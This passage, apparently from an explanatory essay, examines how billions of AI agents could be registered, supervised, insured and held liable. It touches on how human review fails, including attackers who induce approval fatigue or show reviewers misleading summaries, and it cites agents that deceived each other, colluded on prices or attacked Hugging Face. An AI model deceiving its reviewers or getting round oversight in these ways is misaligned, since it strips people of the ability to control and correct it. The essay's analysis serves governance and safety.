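Whoever runs a register that most shops rely on can exclude an agent from much of the economy. A large AI company in that position could make registration slow or expensive for rivals' agents. People who run an agent such as OpenClaw on their own computer might have to switch to a big company's assistant to have an agent shop for them. A government-run register would avoid this commercial conflict of interest but would make it easier for the government to track people and cut off its critics.

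Raskar and colleagues reply that no single operator has to run the whole index. Companies, cloud providers and public bodies could each run parts of it, and each shop could choose which issuers to trust. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest a service similar to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates.

The history of web certificates supports this reply only partly. Anyone can get a certificate free, and there are many issuers. But Let's Encrypt has become the largest, and a few browser makers decide which issuers their browsers trust. In 2018 browsers stopped trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the biggest issuers, after Google and Mozilla found that it had issued some improperly. In that case the browser makers' power protected users. In a market for agents, the companies that make the most popular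 assistants and shopping platforms would probably hold similar power. Unlike most browser makers in the Symantec case, they would often be judging their own competitors.

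## Supervision, liability and law

Even with a complete register, somebody has to notice when an agent is doing harm. The more agents there are, the harder it is for people to approve every important action, such as paying a bill, signing a contract or deleting a file. If each agent takes ten such actions a day, ten billion agents would take 100 billion, or about 12 for each of 8 billion people to check. With 900 billion agents, each person would have over 1,100 to check every day.

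At 30 seconds per check, 12 decisions take six minutes, while 1,100 take more than nine hours. A full-time reviewer could check 960 in an eight-hour day, so 10 billion agents would need about 100 million reviewers, or 3% of the world's workers. Checking the decisions of 900 billion agents would take more reviewers than there are people in the world. The load would also be uneven. An Nvidia employee with the hundred agents that Huang hopes for would have 1,000 decisions to check each day, which is a full-time job.

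### Why people stop checking

People get worse at checking agents' actions long before there are too many to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, name approval fatigue as a core weakness. Users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving them without looking. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

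Even an alert reviewer may lack the information to check an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details of that work as long, dense and scattered across components that can change or disappear. A reviewer who sees only what the agent chooses to report can't check the work independently.

More review can therefore make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who starts out perfectly reliable and gets steadily worse with fatigue. Dangerous actions got through more often when this reviewer was sent every action than when the reviewer was sent about two-thirds of them. This result follows almost directly from the assumption about fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people, so the general finding that review can be excessive is more useful than the specific fraction.

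Reid and colleagues suggest that companies slip known bad actions into the review queue and count how many their reviewers catch. A company could then set a maximum load per reviewer and pause some agents when the queue exceeds it. If five reviewers can each check 200 actions a day carefully, the company can run 100 agents that each take ten consequential actions a day. Few companies would accept such a low limit, so most will look for ways to check less.

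### Ways to check less

The table shows how much human work 10 billion agents would create under different arrangements, still assuming 30 seconds per check. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Arrangement | Actions that reach a person each day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 100 billion | 100 million |
| People check a random 1% | 1 billion | 1 million |
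| People approve the riskiest 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Other AI systems handle all but 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |

Random checks work well for faults that recur. If a million agents running on the same model each make the same mistake once, a 1% sample will include about 10,000 examples. But a single disastrous payment has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, and a reviewer who finds it may be too late to stop it.

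Requiring approval above a spending threshold catches a single large payment but misses many small ones. An agent that must ask before spending more than $100 can make ten purchases of $99. A million assistants that each waste $99 would lose $99 million without needing approval. Some harmful actions, such as emailing somebody's medical records to a stranger, cost nothing. People may also disagree about what is risky. Turan had an AI model judge 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 safe, and the pragmatic one 87.

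Limits on spending and speed need no human attention until an agent reaches them. They have to apply to the principal rather than to each agent, because somebody with a thousand agents and a limit of $100 per agent can spend $100,000. The agent also has to know the current limit. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than the new limit allows. A second check before signing would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would let the company cancel. Such delays take away some of the speed that makes agents useful.

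Only other AI systems can check every action and still keep up with the agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI overseers watch agent markets in real time and pass suspicious cases to automated judges, which can freeze an account or a transaction while they gather evidence. Human experts would see only the hardest cases, which would take much longer than 30 seconds each. If each took half an hour, a million cases a day would need over 60,000 experts.

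False alarms could overwhelm such a system. If 10 billion agents each take ten actions a day and one action in a million is harmful, there are 100,000 harmful actions a day. An overseer that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions would also raise about 100 million false alarms a day, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. The automated judges would have to dismiss nearly all the false alarms without dismissing the real cases.

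The overseers may also make the same mistakes as the agents. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by using a different developer's model as the overseer.

### Training or institutions

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that the usual way of making AI behave well also can't scale to billions of agents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. The essay compares this to a parent correcting a child. The three writers, who all belong to a research team at Google, expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents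 and eventually trillions.

One proposal is to supervise agents through institutions. A court works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Agents would also have roles with set rules, and AI systems with different values would check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine a government agency's risk assessments. People would still hold some of the roles.

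The claim about scale is the weakest part of the argument, because developers train models, not individual agents. If better ratings improve a model, a billion instances of it improve without more ratings. The need for feedback grows with the variety of models and situations rather than the number of agents. Developers have also found ways to use fewer human ratings. Hadfield and Koh describe one of these, constitutional AI, in which a model learns to give answers that fit a written set of principles.

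A better reason to want institutions is that a model trained to satisfy one person may do badly among many. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings revealed private information in about 40% of cases, even when instructed to protect it. Those models are old now, but an agent serving several people still has to keep track of who may know what. Agents that each behave well alone can also do harm together, and rating single answers would not reveal that.

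Institutions work partly because people have something to lose, and agents may have nothing to lose. A judge who takes bribes may go to prison, but an agent may exist for only 40 seconds, and firing it would achieve little. Checks and balances also depend on separate interests, and an auditing agent may not have interests separate from those of a company's agent if both run on the same model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made rules for themselves but often broke them, and the rules mainly helped the attack.

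Evans and colleagues don't test their proposal, so it is best read as an argument for putting more work into institutions. It gives little reason to put less work into training, because a rule for judges is useful only if most judges are inclined to follow it.

### Who is able to act

A framework by Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute sorts agent systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

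| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | Who can stop a harmful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | A company's own agents processing insurance claims | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform they all use | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | The agent's owner or the platform |
| Open environments | Nobody | An assistant dealing with an unknown seller on the web | The agent's owner, if it has one |

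Within one organisation, agents may misunderstand each other or repeat each other's errors, but the organisation can read all the logs and shut everything down. Agents from different organisations may also deceive one another or jointly keep prices high. Each company sees only its own records and can't reverse a deal without the other party's cooperation. A marketplace can solve some of these problems by keeping shared logs, watching for prices that rise together and suspending the sellers responsible.

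Reid and colleagues advise companies whose agents operate in open environments to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. A company can either restrict its own agent to a narrow job or adopt voluntary standards that let agents verify one another. If a failure spreads across several platforms, no single operator can stop it, and it is unclear whether an operator that tried would have legal protection.

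A company can end up in a riskier tier without changing anything. It may build and test a customer-service agent for human customers, who then start sending their AI assistants to deal with it. The company's system now includes agents it doesn't control.

The framework is good for identifying who could fix a problem, but much less useful for choosing a fix, because it lists possible controls without ranking them by effectiveness. It also leaves out dealings between two people's assistants when no organisation governs either assistant. These dealings could be very common if a large fraction of humanity has personal assistants.

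### Keeping agent markets apart

Tomašev and colleagues want to limit how easily trouble among agents spreads to everyone else. They call the markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its "permeability" is how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident if nobody intervenes.

One tool is a separate currency for agents. Suppose agents hold credits worth $10 billion and a chain of automated sales halves the price within a minute. If people can freely exchange credits for dollars, they may rush to sell, and businesses that counted on the money may fail. With a limit of 1% of the credits a day, people could exchange at most $100 million worth on the first day, which would give regulators time to freeze the faulty agents and perhaps reverse the trades.

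Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation would be useless, because agents are valuable only if they affect the outside world. An assistant that books a hotel has to get its user a real room. If a faulty market gives 10,000 rooms to the wrong people, a separate currency won't help the families left without rooms. It also doesn't protect workers whose jobs agents take over, and that job loss may be the largest effect.

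Separation is also hard to maintain. Each company gains by connecting its agents to ordinary customers and money, so it has little reason to hold back unless its rivals do too. Separation protects less as more of the economy moves into agent markets. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as managing a campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. These trials would be a sensible way to learn how much separation a market can have and still be useful.

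### A harmful contract between two agents

Suppose Daniel asks his assistant to rent a bedroom heater for up to $500. A seller's agent offers an outdoor gas heater and wrongly says it is safe indoors. The assistant misreads the price and agrees to a three-year rental costing $4,800. The heater fills the room with carbon monoxide, and Daniel ends up in hospital.

If the assistant were a person, agency law would decide whether the contract binds Daniel. Human agents bind their principals when they act within their actual authority, or within the authority that their principals led others to believe they had. Daniel has a strong argument that he owes nothing if the assistant showed the seller a credential with the $500 limit, but a much weaker one if the seller saw only an ordinary customer account with a saved card.

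But an assistant isn't a legal person, so a court may treat it as Daniel's tool and the contract as his own act. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviews the terms. The act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's program. That provision was written in 1999 with mistyped orders in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers a mistake by the buyer's own program. A consumer in the EU would be better off, because the law there lets people cancel most online contracts within 14 days.

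Daniel may not be able to escape the price under contract law either. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a program's sales of cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court held that it had no right to. The judges asked what the program's author had known when writing it, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. That question is harder to answer for a language model, because its builder may have no idea what it will offer.

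The seller is responsible for its agent's false claim about safety. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Daniel could probably cancel the contract on the same grounds and claim for his injury, if he can prove what the seller's agent said.

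Product liability law applies if a product was defective. The heater's manufacturer would be liable for a faulty heater or a missing warning, but probably not for a sound outdoor heater with a clear label. Daniel might also claim that the assistant was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not money wasted on a bad deal. American courts disagree about whether software is a product.

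| Daniel's loss | Who probably answers for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| $4,300 above his limit | The seller if it could see the limit, otherwise Daniel | Showing what the seller's agent knew |
| A heater unfit for a bedroom | The seller | Proving what its agent said |
| His injury | The seller, and the manufacturer if the heater or label was defective | Deciding how far each caused it |
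| The assistant's misreading of the price | Often nobody but Daniel | The assistant's terms of service and the limits of product law |

The last row matters most when there are billions of assistants. If a million of them each overpay by $5, the total loss is $5 million, but nobody will sue over $5. A regulator or a group lawsuit could recover the money, although many companies' terms forbid group lawsuits.

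Hadfield and Koh consider requiring a registered person or company to answer for everything an agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and users are giving agents increasingly vague instructions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. That could work for a company's team of agents, but it fits Daniel's case badly because his assistant and the seller's agent were on opposite sides and have no shared funds to compensate him.

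### What insurers are doing

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so an ordinary business policy may no longer cover a chatbot's mistakes. Some companies sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began in 2025 to insure businesses against AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance to a safety standard called AIUC-1, which, according to Reid and colleagues, requires logging the chain of steps that agents take.

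Insurers' main worry is correlated failure. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. It expects about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million in total, and if the claims are independent, it will very rarely get more than 130. If all the customers' agents run on one model, a single fault could produce 10,000 claims costing $1 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

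Insurers could charge more when many customers use the same model, which would give companies a reason to vary their agents. They could also cap the total they pay for any one fault, but then victims would not be fully compensated when a fault shared by many similar agents causes a disaster.

### The law as it stands

Most laws that affect agents apply to AI in general or to electronic contracts, and place their duties on companies or people.

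| Rule | Who has the duties | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, work to reduce serious risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The system's provider and its deployer | Risk management, logs and human oversight |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Published safety plans (large companies only) and reports of serious incidents |
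| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone sued who developed, modified or used the AI | No defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Companies offering it to the public | Responsibility for content, and for some services a security assessment |
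| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary limits on agents' powers and a person who is accountable |

The high-risk part of the EU AI Act covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and most of its duties don't apply yet. It requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them, and it mentions the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, but it doesn't specify how many decisions one person can properly oversee. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national law would still govern much of Daniel's case.

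The United States has no general federal law on AI agents, which leaves much to the states. California's SB 53 concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A million agents that each did $1,000 of damage would reach that total, but it is unclear whether a court would treat the damage as a single incident.

China's 2023 measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover many of the agents that companies run internally. China's e-commerce law, like American and Singaporean law, holds people to the contracts their automated systems make.

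None of these rules places duties on an individual agent or limits how many agents a person or company may run. The AI Act comes closest to counting agents, since it lets the European Commission consider a model's number of users when deciding whether to place it under the stricter rules. A model is presumed to have a large reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. This threshold counts businesses, so one with a single agent has the same weight as one with 100,000.

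A law can limit the effect of large numbers of agents without counting them. In the United States, the BOTS Act of 2016 makes it illegal to use software to get round a ticket seller's limit on purchases. If the limit is four tickets, a person with a thousand agents may still buy only four. Limits per person on job applications or benefit claims would work the same way.

### Developers, hosts or individual agents

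For faults that many agents share, supervising developers works better than supervising agents one by one. Suppose 90% of 10 billion agents run on five developers' models. A regulator that supervised those five companies could reach 9 billion agents, and one correction to a model could repair a fault in all its copies. Supervising each agent separately would require billions of inspections, and many agents would stop running before they were inspected.

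It works less well for faults that arise from how people use agents. The developer of the model behind Daniel's assistant didn't set his $500 limit or advertise the heater. Developers also can't recall a model that anyone can download, and no developer sees what happens when its agents deal with a rival's. Even a company with full control may not act in time. OpenAI ran every agent on the July message board and still missed the warnings.

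Hosting services can cut off agents that run on downloaded models, including agents with no principal. These services usually know who pays for a server but not what its agents are doing, so they are better at stopping an agent that someone has already identified than at finding one.

Supervising agents individually makes sense where a single agent can do serious harm. Hadfield and Koh suggest licences for agents in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, like those for human professions. An agent that can move $10 million should have its own tests, limits and named supervisor, but one that sorts a family's photographs doesn't need them. The cost of such a scheme depends on how many agents have dangerous powers, and a company can keep that number small however many agents it runs.

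All of these approaches give a few organisations more power. A regulator that can order five developers to change their models can affect most of the world's assistants in a day, and so can the developers themselves. A mistaken order or a bad update would cause the kind of shared failure that supervision is meant to prevent. Trying each change on a small share of agents first would reduce that danger, though it would delay urgent repairs.
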